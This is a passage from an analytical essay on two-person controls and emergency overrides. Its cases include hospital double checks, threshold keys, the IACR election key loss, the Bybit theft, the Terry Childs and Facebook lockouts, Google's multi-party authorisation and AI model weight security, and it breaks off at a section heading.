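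Repetition also makes the check less thorough. The Sydney hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, and its policy required a second nurse to check roughly 1,250 of them. In the simulation in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff carried out a median of one of the seven items in a double check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had checked the incorrect step and accepted it.

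*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of 14 studies by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), found that nurses skip checks or do them less thoroughly when they are interrupted or short of time, when no colleague is free, when the medicine seems harmless and when the medication room is crowded. Some hospitals give nurses tabards to signal that they should not be disturbed. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* reports that the tabards reduced interruptions but did not consistently reduce errors.

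Fatigue probably matters too, though the trials of double checking didn't measure it. In *The Working Hours of Hospital Staff Nurses and Patient Safety* (2004), Ann Rogers and colleagues had American nurses keep logbooks and found that they were about three times as likely to make an error on shifts of 12.5 hours or more. A second nurse near the end of the same long shift is likely to be tired as well, and so less able to catch the additional errors.

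### What the checks cost

A double check at a children's hospital in Sydney took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, not counting the time the first nurse spent looking for her. Across the hospital, this came to about 133 nursing hours a day and A$2.7 million a year. For England, the trial registry ISRCTN (2026) puts the cost to the National Health Service at between £412 million and £1.28 billion a year. That estimate seems to use the same 6.4 minutes, so it may depend heavily on how the Sydney hospital worked.

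Whether double checks are worth the time depends on how many patients they protect. Koyama and colleagues cite studies in which nurses made errors in 20 to 25 percent of doses, and about 1 to 4 percent of those errors caused harm. If 20 percent of doses involve an error and 2 percent of those errors cause harm, about four doses in every 1,000 would harm a patient. If double checks prevented a quarter of that harm, which is a guess, they would protect one patient for about every 107 hours of the second nurse's time. That time is well spent if it prevents a child's death but hard to justify if it prevents a mild rash, especially on a ward where nobody has time to answer call bells.

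Waiting for a second nurse can also harm patients directly by delaying medicine they need urgently. Studies of double checking have hardly measured this loss from delay, D.

A feasibility study in England, due to run from September 2026 to April 2028, will help six clinical services move from double to single checking, then count errors, delays and omitted care. It is part of a five-year programme that also plans a full trial in which wards adopt the change at different times (Halligan, 2025). A cancer centre in Singapore has already made double checks optional, after staff complained that they were a "ritualistic chant" and an attempt to make them independent failed. It recorded four errors a year afterwards, compared with six to eight before. These counts come from incident reports and are far too small to show an improvement, but they don't suggest a large rise in errors.

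### When overrides become routine

Hospitals also limit who can open a patient's record, but the limits can't be too strict. A patient may arrive unconscious in a department that has never treated her, and the doctor needs to know her allergies at once. Rostad writes in the doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) that care is too unpredictable for fixed rules, and that in a crisis access to information matters more than privacy. Most electronic record systems therefore have an emergency override.

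Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such overrides. Staff used them so often, and in so many parts of the hospital, that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions. The log was also too large to audit properly. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites Norwegian figures showing that 12,298 staff, about 45 percent of users, had authorised themselves to open records and had opened about half of 100,000 patients' files this way.

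Heavy use of overrides was more likely due to ordinary permissions that didn't match the way staff worked, for instance when patients moved between wards, than to snooping. But routine overrides make the few improper ones hard to find. If a hospital logs 500,000 overrides a year and an auditor needs three minutes for each, reviewing them all takes 25,000 hours, or about 15 full-time staff. Reviewing 500 takes 25 hours. The best way to make the log useful is therefore to give people the ordinary access they need, even though this looks like loosening security.

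### The death of Charlene Murphey

In December 2017, Charlene Murphey, 75, was recovering from a brain bleed at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. She was anxious about lying in a scanner, so a doctor prescribed Versed, a sedative. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, went to get it from an electronic medicine cabinet that normally releases only the drugs on a patient's list.

1. Vaught typed "VE" and did not find Versed. The cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam.
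2. She used the override, which opened up a much larger range of drugs, and typed "VE" again.
3. She selected the first result, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.
4. Vecuronium is a powder and Versed is a liquid. Vaught mixed the powder with fluid and injected it.
5. She left Murphey waiting for the scan. Staff later found her unresponsive, and she died the next day.

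Vaught admitted the mistake at once. The hospital fired her, but health regulators learned of the error only from an anonymous tip in 2018. Prosecutors charged her with reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult.

At the trial in March 2022, the prosecution argued that Vaught had ignored several warnings, starting with the override. The cabinet had displayed alerts, the vial's cap carried a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent, and an experienced nurse should have wondered why the drug was a powder when Versed is a liquid. She had then failed to watch the patient. The prosecutors saw this as a refusal to pay attention rather than an ordinary slip.

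The defence said overrides were normal at Vanderbilt. The hospital had recently introduced a new records system, the cabinets didn't work properly with it, and nurses used overrides to avoid delays. Vaught told the state nursing board that staff used overrides every day, even to get bags of fluid. Murphey's care had involved at least 20 overrides in three days. But a Vanderbilt medication safety officer testified that the hospital had fixed the technical problems some weeks before Murphey's death.

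The jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

Both accounts can be largely true. If nurses had needed 20 overrides for one patient in three days, another override prompt was unlikely to alarm anyone, and the hospital was responsible for that. But routine overrides don't explain why Vaught failed to read the vial. An independent check probably would have caught the error, because a second nurse who compared the vial with the prescription would have seen two different names. Vaught had a trainee with her that day, but the trainee was there to learn, and talking to her may have distracted Vaught.

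Requiring more letters in the search would have been a less demanding fix. "VE" matches both drugs, but typing five letters ("VERSE" or "VECUR") distinguishes them, and some cabinets can now require five. The conviction may also have made hospitals less safe. Nursing organisations warned that nurses would hide their mistakes if honest reports could lead to prosecution, as pilots hide illnesses that could ground them.

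### What makes a check worth having

Hospitals should probably reserve double checks for a short list of medicines and steps where an error could kill, such as calculating a child's dose of an opioid. A nurse asked to do five double checks in a shift can give each one more attention than a nurse asked to do fifty.

There is some evidence against double-checking only a short list of drugs. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that 24 of the 35 units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation reported at least five errors a year, compared with 8 of the 30 that checked every drug and 9 of the 24 that checked none. But it seems unlikely that checking a few drugs is more dangerous than checking none. Units with many errors may have introduced selective checks in response, or units that think carefully about risk may report errors more honestly.

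The task itself has to make the two checks independent, since nurses in Sydney who were told to check independently did so 1 percent of the time. Software could require the second nurse to enter her own calculated dose before it displayed the first nurse's answer. A bar-code scanner can match the vial to the prescription without a second nurse, so boredom and deference to a senior colleague don't affect the match. In one study of rural American hospitals, 4 of 12 errors reached patients where staff scanned bar codes, compared with 9 of 10 under double checks, though these numbers are tiny.

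The second nurse must also be able to refuse to approve a dose. A junior nurse who stops a senior colleague's injection delays treatment and may embarrass the colleague, and she will usually be wrong. Managers need to treat those false alarms as part of the job. If she never refuses anything, they should find out whether her colleagues make no mistakes or she has stopped looking. They can test this without putting a patient at risk by planting errors in a simulation.

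## Split cryptographic keys: the lost IACR election key and the Bybit theft

A tired nurse can sign for a double check she never did. Cryptography allows a stricter two-person rule, because a computer can block an action until enough people supply their parts of a key. A threshold key is a cryptographic key split among n holders so that any k of them can use it, but fewer than k cannot. The mathematics is very reliable, but the holders can lose their parts, conspire, trust a screen that shows false information, or give in to threats.

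### How to split a key

If a key is simply cut into pieces, each piece reveals part of the secret, and losing one makes the key unusable. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published a better method in 1979, and George Blakley independently found another that year.

Shamir's method relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step. Each holder receives one of the heights at steps one, two and three, which are 10, 13 and 16.

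Any two holders can recover the secret. The first two see that the line rises from 10 to 13 in one step, so it must have started at 7. The first holder alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at step one. If the slope were 1, the secret would be 9, and if it were 4, the secret would be 6. Real systems use enormous numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, which leaves every possible secret as likely as before, so a thief with one share learns nothing about the secret, however fast his computer is.

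The scheme uses a parabola to require three holders, because many parabolas pass through any two points but only one passes through three. In general, it takes k points to determine a curve whose equation has k − 1 as its highest power.

In the basic method, someone has to reassemble the key and could keep a copy. Later threshold systems avoid this by having each holder apply their share to the message separately and then combining the results, so the whole key never exists in one place.

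### Lockout and theft

When a key is split so that any k holders can use it together, the owners are locked out if fewer than k holders still have their shares, and theft becomes possible if at least k holders are corrupt. Raising k makes theft harder and lockout more likely.

Let f be the chance that a holder loses their share, m the chance that a holder is malicious, and C(n, i) the number of ways to choose i people from n. If the holders are independent of one another, then:

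**Chance of lockout = the sum of C(n, i) × (1 − f)^i × f^(n − i), for i from 0 to k − 1**

**Chance of theft = the sum of C(n, i) × m^i × (1 − m)^(n − i), for i from k to n**

Take an invented case in which f is 5% and m is 1%. When any two of three holders can act, a lockout requires at least two of them to lose their shares. The chance is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The same sum with 0.01 and 0.99 gives the chance of theft. Other arrangements come out as follows:

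| Holders needed | Lockout | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 5% | 1% |
| One of three | 0.01% | 3% |
| Two of two | 9.8% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Three of three | 14.3% | 0.0001% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 0.001% |

Requiring two of three key holders carries less risk of both theft and lockout than relying on a single holder, which is why it is such a common choice. Requiring all three makes theft practically impossible but nearly triples the risk of lockout compared with a single holder. On these numbers, moving from three of three to two of three cuts the chance of lockout by 13.5 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by 0.03 points. Requiring all three is therefore better only if a theft would do more than about 450 times as much harm as a lockout.

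The table makes three of three look slightly better than it is, because every share is needed and a malicious holder can also block everyone else by refusing to take part.

### The election nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) runs the main academic conferences on cryptography. In October 2025 its members began voting to fill three director and four officer posts. The association used Helios, a free voting system that runs in a web browser, and three members of its election committee acted as trustees. The count was supposed to work like this:

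1. Each trustee generates a private key, which they keep secret, and a matching public key.
2. The voter's browser encrypts the ballot so that nobody can open it without all three private keys.
3. Helios publishes the encrypted ballots. Multiplying them together produces an encrypted total, so nobody has to open a single ballot.
4. Each trustee uses their private key on the total, and the three results together reveal who has won.

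Voting closed on 16 November. Two trustees uploaded their results, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his private key. Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* quotes IACR as calling this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The keys are computer files, and Rude Vulture's *A cryptography research body held an election* reported that Ben Adida, who created Helios, thought the missing one had probably been "misplaced or mistakenly deleted". Yung was experienced in the field, having co-written a 1994 paper on one of the first threshold systems with a proof of security.

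IACR had required all three trustees so that no two of them could work out the result or read individual votes. Helios publishes each encrypted ballot, so anyone with all the keys could decrypt the ballots one by one. Colluding trustees would mainly have learned how their colleagues voted. They could hardly have changed the result unnoticed, because the encrypted ballots were public and others could check the count.

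A breach of ballot secrecy would have embarrassed the association and perhaps damaged some careers. Losing the count meant holding the election again. Members had cast 932 votes in the previous year's election, according to IACR (2024) minutes. If a similar number voted again and each took ten minutes, the rerun took them about 155 hours, on top of the organisers' work and a delay of more than a month. It is hard to believe a breach would have been 450 times as bad. The 5% chance of loss may be too high for a real trustee, since Adida said such errors had been very rare at IACR. But even at 1%, a breach would have to be about 100 times as bad as a rerun to justify requiring all three. A breach might well be that bad in a country whose government punishes people for how they vote.

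### What the association changed

IACR cancelled the result and opened a new vote on 21 November with the same candidates. It promised clearer written procedures for trustees and a threshold of two out of three. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla, whose term as president was ending, replaced him. The new vote presumably succeeded, because the following March RSAC (2026), the organiser of a large security conference, described Allison Bishop, vice-president before the election, as IACR's president.

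Two colluding trustees can now do what IACR originally wanted to prevent. That loss of protection seems acceptable for the association, but setting up a threshold is also awkward. Speakers on the podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2025) said that the standard version of Helios had no threshold mode, although other programmers had built versions that did. They also explained why creating the shares is difficult. If one person generates the key and hands out the parts, everyone has to trust that person. Sending the parts over a network requires a secure channel, which needs its own keys. The holders can instead create the key jointly, but this may take several rounds of messages, any of which can fail. Bernhard, who works on voting systems, described trustees of another system sitting in a room together with their tablets.

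Backups would have been a simpler fix. If each of the three trustees kept a second copy elsewhere, with its own 5% chance of loss, the chance that a trustee would lose both copies would be 0.25%. The chance of lockout would fall from 14.3% to about 0.75%, almost as low as under a two-of-three rule. Even if the extra copy doubled the chance that a share fell into the wrong hands, the chance of theft would be 0.0008%, far below the 0.03% under a two-of-three rule.

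In principle, then, backups are the better choice for anyone who really fears collusion. They help less if both copies are on the same laptop or the owner forgets the one password that opens them, and they don't help if a trustee dies or refuses to cooperate. A threshold covers those cases, so it is probably better for a key that has to last for years. For a month-long election, IACR could also have asked the trustees to decrypt a dummy ballot before voting opened, which would have revealed a key that was already missing with almost no effort.

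### Bybit: three signers and one false screen

On 21 February 2025 thieves took $1.46 billion in the cryptocurrency ether from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. News reports called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Bybit had kept the money in a multi-signature wallet, which moves money only after enough signers have signed. Each signer has a complete key rather than a share of one, but the control works like a threshold key. At least three people had to approve each transfer, and at least three approved the one that enabled the theft.

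Sygnia, a security company, investigated for Bybit. Its findings and later analyses suggest that the theft went like this:

1. The attackers took over the computer of a developer at Safe Wallet, the company that supplied the signing software. They worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid notice.
2. They added malicious code to the web page on which customers review transfers. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that the code acted only on certain Bybit wallets, so other customers had no reason to complain.
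3. Bybit's signers opened what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, with the right destination on the screen, and approved it.
4. They had in fact signed a request that handed control of the wallet to the attackers, according to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*.
5. Two minutes after the theft the malicious code was gone from Safe Wallet's site, as Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reported.

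Sygnia blamed the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reported that Sygnia had found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. If that interim finding holds, nobody stole a key and no signer was corrupt. The signers were deceived insiders, much like a second nurse who is told the wrong weight and then checks the multiplication.

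This kind of common-cause failure invalidates the earlier arithmetic. If each of three signers had an independent 1% chance of approving a fraudulent transfer, all three would approve it one time in a million. Suppose instead that attackers have a 1% chance each year of altering the page all three rely on, and that each signer then has a 90% chance of believing it. The chance of theft is 0.01 × 0.9³, or about 0.7% a year, which is about 7,000 times higher.

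More signers would have helped very little. With ten people looking at the same page, the chance would still be about 0.35%. If there were only three signers, but one of them examined the transaction on a separate device with software from another supplier and caught nine in ten altered requests, the chance would fall to 0.08%. Matching that with everyone using the original page would take about 24 signers.

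The separate device has to show what the signature will do. Calling the colleague who asked for the transfer wouldn't have been enough, because he would have truthfully confirmed that he had asked for one. A second device is also of little use if it shows only a long string of characters that no human can interpret, because a signer who sees such strings every day will learn to approve them, just as nurses learn to click through overrides.

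Bybit could also have reduced the loss, L. It was dangerous to let the same approval authorise both routine transfers and changes in who controls the wallet. The wallet could have enforced a day's wait before any change of control, and somebody might then have noticed that the change was unauthorised. Exchanges seldom need to replace the program behind a wallet within the hour, so the delay would cause almost no inconvenience. Dividing the money among several wallets would also have helped, as long as the signers didn't approve transfers from all of them through the same page on the same afternoon.

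### Does splitting a key make people give in?

Thieves who can't deceive the key holders may threaten them instead. *The Other Insiders*, a slide presentation by a US Air Force Academy cadet interning at Sandia National Laboratories, suggests that dividing control may make each person more willing to give in to a threat, and that this effect may grow with the number of holders (Applegate, 2014). One slide imagines a holder thinking, "How important is my part of the code anyway?"

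The idea is plausible. A manager who alone can open a vault knows that giving in means losing the money. If the vault needs two managers, each can tell himself that his half is worthless without the other's, and that his colleague may refuse. If the colleague has already given in, a frightened manager might think that refusing is pointless, although his own half is then the only thing protecting the vault.

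Still, the effect would have to be quite large for splitting the key to do more harm than good. Suppose a lone holder would give in half the time. A gang that needs two holders does better only if each gives in more than 71% of the time, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about a half. If it needs five, each must give in more than 87% of the time. These figures assume that the gang can reach every holder and that the holders decide separately. Finding and controlling five families is much harder than one, but holders who are together may not decide separately. The gang can threaten one in front of the other, so adding a second holder can also give it another hostage.

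Applegate planned a survey to test the idea. It would describe control by one, two or five people, assets such as $50 million, and threats ranging from an injury to the death of the holder, a co-worker or the holder's family. The slides give no results, so they offer a hypothesis without evidence. Even a completed survey would have limits, because people may misjudge what they would do at gunpoint. It could still show whether the same person expects to give in sooner when others hold part of the key.

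The presentation cites the Brink's-Mat and Northern Bank robberies. At Brink's-Mat, the outer doors needed two keys and the inner doors two combinations. Both robberies show that coercion can defeat two-person control, but not that requiring two people made anyone give in more easily. A lone manager whose family was held hostage would almost certainly have opened the Northern Bank vault too.

The slides also badly understate the Northern Bank haul. They put it at £1.2 million in cash, compared with £26 million in gold for Brink's-Mat, but Pedersen's history puts it at £26.5 million. The error doesn't affect the hypothesis, but it makes the Northern Bank robbery look like a much smaller failure of two-person control than it was.

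No sensible bank wants its managers to let their families die to protect its money, so it is better to limit what robbers gain when a manager gives in. A time lock stops even a willing manager from opening the vault early, although a gang that has already held a family overnight may be prepared to wait. Putting one of the necessary holders in another city would be harder to overcome, especially if the local staff don't know that person's name and so can't pass it on as an employee did at Brink's-Mat. With a cryptographic key, the third holder can be in another country, but the owners then have to make a telephone call and wait each time they want their own money.

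## Locked-out engineers: San Francisco in 2008 and Facebook in 2021

In July 2008, San Francisco could not administer its computer network for 12 days because the only engineer with access refused to hand over the passwords. In October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected Facebook's network, and the company could not repair it for six or seven hours, partly because its security measures slowed the engineers down. Facebook had plenty of qualified engineers, but their normal and emergency routes to the equipment failed at the same time.

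### How one engineer came to hold every password

Terry Childs was the principal network engineer in San Francisco's technology department. From 2005 he built FiberWAN, a fibre-optic network that came to serve more than 65 city departments. Repairing or changing it required an administrator's password. Childs became the only person who had that password, according to *The People v. Terry Childs* (2013), the California Court of Appeal ruling that upheld his later conviction.

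At first all the network engineers could see the configurations (the instructions that make the routers work), and Childs shared the password with his assistant, Glacier Ybanez. When Ybanez returned in spring 2007 after many months on another assignment, Childs had changed the passwords and moved the backup configurations off a shared server. Childs refused to give him access, fearing that he would pass the passwords to management. Ybanez said he would if asked, because the passwords didn't belong to him.

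That May, a department had trouble reaching a state database while Childs was away without his phone or laptop, and Ybanez couldn't log in to fix it. Their supervisor, Herbert Tong, knew the network now depended on Childs. But Tong was under pressure to finish the project, and he feared Childs would work less if confronted. He hoped to finish within nine months and then move Childs to another job.

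Tong's decision was understandable, but waiting gave Childs time to make a refusal much more damaging. Childs erased the saved configurations from the core routers, so a power cut would leave the routers blank until he reloaded the configurations. He disabled password recovery on the departments' devices. In February 2008 he refused Tong's direct instruction to give Ybanez access, and then refused to give Tong the passwords. When the department warned of layoffs that spring, he told a colleague that he had "the keys to the kingdom", a remark he later called a joke.

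The city had a crude emergency override. Before a long absence, Childs would give Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords, and Tong would hand it back unopened to prove he hadn't used them. Nobody checked that the passwords worked, and the city had no envelope while Childs was at work.

Ybanez once had the password, but Childs changed it. So besides sharing the password, the city needed a rule that no administrator could remove another's access alone.

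### Twelve days without control

In June 2008 Childs angrily confronted a security manager who had come to inventory the equipment, and his managers decided to reassign him. On 9 July they asked him for the passwords at a meeting, while colleagues listened on a speakerphone, ready to test them. He claimed he no longer had access, then gave passwords that didn't work. The real ones were on a city laptop in his backpack. The city suspended him, and police arrested him three days later.

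The network kept running, but nobody could diagnose faults, change settings or connect new departments. The city postponed a planned power shutdown on 19 July because the configurations might not have survived it. Oates reports in *Rogue San Francisco sysadmin coughs up passwords* that on 21 July Childs gave the passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, who had visited him in jail. In 2010 a jury convicted Childs of disrupting or denying computer services to an authorised user. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison, and he later had to pay almost $1.5 million in restitution.

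Staff spent $220,000 worth of time regaining access, and the city paid consultants another $646,000 to evaluate the network. The city probably spent much of the larger sum because it no longer trusted the network. In Childs's locked laboratory, staff had found devices running inside padlocked filing cabinets, with cables fed through holes in the sides. Someone could have used these devices to enter the network from outside, so recovering the passwords didn't show that the network was safe.

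### Why some engineers took his side

*Terry Childs*, a set of teaching notes from Loyola University Chicago, says that Childs had at least some legitimate reasons for his actions, and that the definition of the crime he was charged with covers much of a network administrator's daily work. For example, an engineer who takes a server offline to repair it also disrupts a computer service. At the trial, three experts said it was unwise to give a password over a speakerphone, and a defence expert said that managers generally don't need administrative access.

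Childs said he was protecting the network from careless managers. Prosecutors then helped his case by including network user names and passwords in a court exhibit (Preimesberger, 2008, *San Francisco Network Passwords Spilled by Prosecutors*). Others blamed the managers for letting the situation develop. eWEEK's *Childs Sentenced in SF FiberWAN Case, but Bosses Also Bear Blame* argued that securing a network is never a job for one person.

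These are good reasons for refusing to read out a password in a meeting, though Childs could have offered to give it privately to Ybanez, a senior network engineer who had used the earlier password. But these reasons don't explain why he gave false passwords. His claim to have been protecting the network is also weaker because he had applied to copyright the city's configurations in his own name, and the application put the locations of some network devices in the public record.

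The network never went down, as his defenders also point out, but that was partly luck. If all the core routers had lost power during those 12 days, the network could have stayed down for days, because only Childs had the backup.

### One command at Facebook

On 4 October 2021 Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp became unreachable all over the world. Facebook (2021) published an explanation the next day by Santosh Janardhan, its vice-president for infrastructure. He described this sequence:

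1. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the capacity of the backbone, the private network linking Facebook's data centres, disconnected the whole backbone.
2. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug let it through.
3. Smaller facilities run Facebook's servers for DNS, the internet's address book. These servers withdraw their own network addresses from the internet if they can't reach the data centres, because that normally means their connection is faulty. They all lost contact and withdrew.
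4. Other computers could no longer find Facebook. Many of the internal tools that engineers use to investigate outages also relied on DNS, so those stopped working too.
5. Engineers couldn't get in remotely. The ordinary network was down, and so was the "out-of-band" network, a separate route meant for such cases.
6. The company sent engineers to the data centres. The buildings were hard to enter, and the routers were hard to modify even for someone standing next to them. Engineers needed extra time to activate the secure access procedures before they could restore the backbone.

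The third step turned a sensible precaution into a common-cause failure. Withdrawing one faulty site protects users, who can use another, but here every site withdrew at once.

The audit tool took the place of a second person, and nobody outside Facebook can tell whether a human reviewer would have done better. Communications of the ACM noted that the details of the command, the tool and the bug remain uncertain. Facebook declined to add to its post.

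Other systems also seem to have depended on the failed network. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that employees lost email and internal messaging and that their office badges stopped working. A rumour that engineers had cut their way to the servers with an angle grinder was wrong. HotHardware's *Was Facebook's Outage Really An Accident, A Hack Or Sabotage?* quotes the New York Times's clarification that physical security had caused problems but nobody had needed a saw or a grinder.

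Once the backbone was back, switching everything on at once could have overloaded the electrical systems and caused new crashes. Facebook avoided this because its engineers had rehearsed for years by deliberately taking services, data centres and whole regions offline, although they had never rehearsed losing the backbone.

### Was the slow repair worth it?

Janardhan thought much better everyday security was worth a slower recovery "from a hopefully rare event like this", though he gave no figures.

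Bisnow put the outage at more than six hours and reported an estimate of over $100 million in lost revenue. ThousandEyes' *Facebook Outage Analysis*, based on measurements from outside the company, put it at more than seven hours. The loss was therefore roughly $15 million an hour. Facebook has not said how much of the delay came from physical security. If it was two hours, and such an outage happens once in ten years, the security costs about $3 million a year in revenue lost to slower repairs.

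A serious breach of users' data might cost $5 billion, the US Federal Trade Commission's 2019 penalty against Facebook for privacy violations. On these figures, the security pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such a breach by about one in 1,700, which seems likely for a company with data on billions of people. This calculation leaves out the harm to shops that couldn't sell and people who couldn't log in to other services through Facebook, although a breach would hurt outsiders too.

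Janardhan was therefore probably right about the doors and the routers, since tamper-resistant routers protect users' data. But that trade-off doesn't justify the other causes of delay. Nobody was protected by having an emergency network that failed along with the main one. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reported that employees also couldn't use the company's own security log-in, which made recovery harder. Facebook could have kept the strong doors and still had emergency access that depended less on its main network.

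Network operators drew much the same lesson the next day. One advised keeping physical keys to access-controlled rooms and storing them outside the same access control. Jim Deleskie (2021), in *Re: Disaster Recovery Process*, replied that a fire axe also opens doors and costs much less than adding 15 minutes to an outage. An axe would not help with a tamper-resistant router, but his cost comparison is reasonable, since 15 minutes at $15 million an hour comes to nearly $4 million.

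### Keeping hands off the machines

Google's published methods are meant to guard against both a lone insider like Childs and a mistake like Facebook's. For most changes, an engineer writes the change to a program or its settings, a colleague reviews it, and an automated system builds and installs the reviewed version. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, named after the system that runs programs across the company's machines, explains that this process limits what an employee can do alone, whether that employee is malicious, has lost control of an account or has received access by mistake.

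Engineers sometimes need to act directly, for example to stop a program that is misbehaving. Google has them do it through a "safe proxy", a program that stands between the engineer and the machine:

1. The engineer sends the command to the proxy, because the machine rejects direct connections except in emergencies.
2. The proxy records the command and checks that the engineer belongs to a group allowed to use it.
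3. If the command is risky, the proxy waits for someone in a second group to approve it. Google calls this multi-party authorisation.
4. The proxy runs the command and sends back the result.

The approver sees the exact command, which is easier to judge than a request for general access. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of a book by Google engineers, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues warn that an engineer may still be afraid to refuse a manager standing at their desk. They suggest that a security team independently audit some approvals afterwards. They also warn that if the approvers' computers are alike, one attacker may be able to take over all of them. For very risky operations, they recommend a further confirmation on a separate, secured phone, much like the second device that Bybit's signers lacked.

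Google estimates that this approach could have prevented or reduced about 13 percent of the outages it has evaluated. The figure is Google's own, but it suggests that a two-person rule can save time as well as cause delays. A proxy can also make changes take effect gradually. If Facebook's command had shut down a few links at a time, engineers might have stopped it before the last link went down, though it's hard to be sure without knowing what the command was.

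Google's *Emergency Response* describes an outage similar to Facebook's. Engineers considered a change to Google's anti-abuse systems safe, so they tested it less strictly than usual. The change went out worldwide on a Friday and made nearly every public service and many internal tools crash repeatedly. Some engineers moved to "panic rooms", secure rooms with backup access. The engineer who had made the change reversed it within five minutes, and services began to recover, though some took up to an hour.

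Google admits that it was lucky, because the engineer happened to be watching the channels where colleagues were complaining. Google's network could also still carry the correction, while Facebook's could not. The difference between five minutes and six hours is therefore weak evidence of which company was better prepared.

### A way back in that still works

An emergency route must not depend on the system that has failed. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes such a dependence at Google in September 2012, when the company emailed thousands of employees that the wifi password on its commuter buses had changed. So many of them looked up the new password that the company's password manager failed. It had not failed in five years, and the engineer on duty had never repaired it. Restarting it required a smart card from a safe, but the safe's combination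 was stored in the password manager, so staff eventually used a power drill on the safe.

The same book's chapter on recovery, also from Google, says that emergency access can't rely on the company's usual login service. It adds that temporary credentials, the digital passes that let an engineer log in for a limited time, are safer if stolen but become a "time bomb" if they expire during an outage and the service that renews them is down.

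Suppose that an engineer renews a credential only when it runs out, and that a seven-hour outage or a theft may come at any moment:

| Credential lasts | Chance that it expires during the outage | Average time that a thief can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 58% | 6 hours |
| 24 hours | 29% | 12 hours |
| 7 days | 4% | 3.5 days |

Staggering the renewals would avoid much of this conflict. If five engineers hold 12-hour credentials that expire at unrelated times, the chance that all five credentials will expire before the outage ends is about 7 percent. The chance returns to 58 percent if the engineers all log in at nine each morning.

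Google advises customers to keep passwords for emergency accounts on its cloud service in physical vaults in several offices and not to rely on password-manager software. The accounts' security keys should be stored elsewhere, so that a thief who opens one vault doesn't get both the password and the key.

Staff also have to practise. The recovery chapter recommends making emergency exercises compulsory and keeping emergency tools as similar as possible to everyday ones, because people under stress fall back on habit.

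### Every way back in is also a way in

After a fire cut the power to two of the network's sites in March 2008, Childs installed equipment with modems there so that he could restore the routers from home. His managers had earlier refused to buy such equipment, calling it unnecessary and insecure. The modems would have been useful after another fire, but they also let him enter the network without leaving a record.

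Barrett and colleagues recommend giving an override to very few people, allowing its use only from panic rooms, monitoring every use and regularly testing the override. For its most sensitive services, Google requires a second person's approval even in an emergency. The only exception is a lockout, when the approval system may be broken. One engineer can then log in alone with keys that Google keeps offline in tamper-resistant hardware, and Google records the whole session.

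Those records are weaker protection than they seem. Barrett and colleagues say that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many tools for recording commands, and that even a full transcript can be hard to follow. They therefore suggest that teams review the past week's overrides together, since a close colleague is most likely to notice someone repeatedly opening a system they don't need. The team can also ask whether a safer everyday tool would have done the job, which helps keep overrides from becoming routine, as they did in hospitals.

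A weekly review is too late to stop someone who copies secrets on Monday and resigns on Tuesday. An immediate alert to several colleagues would be better, like the buzzer that sounds in the cockpit when someone enters the emergency code, before the door unlocks.

An insider may be able to cause an emergency that loosens access controls. Suppose servers check a central database to see whose access the company has cancelled. To avoid a lockout, they could let everyone in when the database is unreachable, but then a dismissed employee with an old credential could get in by overloading the connection to the database. Google's recovery chapter recommends giving each server its own copy of the list of cancelled credentials. During an outage, a server might still admit someone dismissed that morning, but it would keep out everyone dismissed before its copy was last updated.

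## Model weights: limiting what AI developers' staff can copy

AI developers restrict their own staff mainly to stop anyone copying a model's weights, because nobody can recall a copy. A company can cancel a stolen password because its own computers check passwords, but stolen weights are a large file that can run on any sufficiently powerful machine without contacting the developer. A court could order a known thief to delete the file, but nobody could prove that he had kept no other copy.

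*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, indicates what a thief would gain. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million, and training Gemini Ultra cost Google nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that models process. At least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly. RAND cites leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

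The loss from a successful theft, L in the earlier formula, is therefore almost as high if the company catches the thief the next day as if it never does. The loss from delay, D, is usually small, because a researcher who waits an hour for a second approver loses only an hour. The main exception is a fault in a public service that engineers must repair at once. A two-person rule thus suits weights better than it suits a cockpit, and most of the argument is about how much ordinary research time the rule takes up.

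### What RAND's five levels ask about insiders

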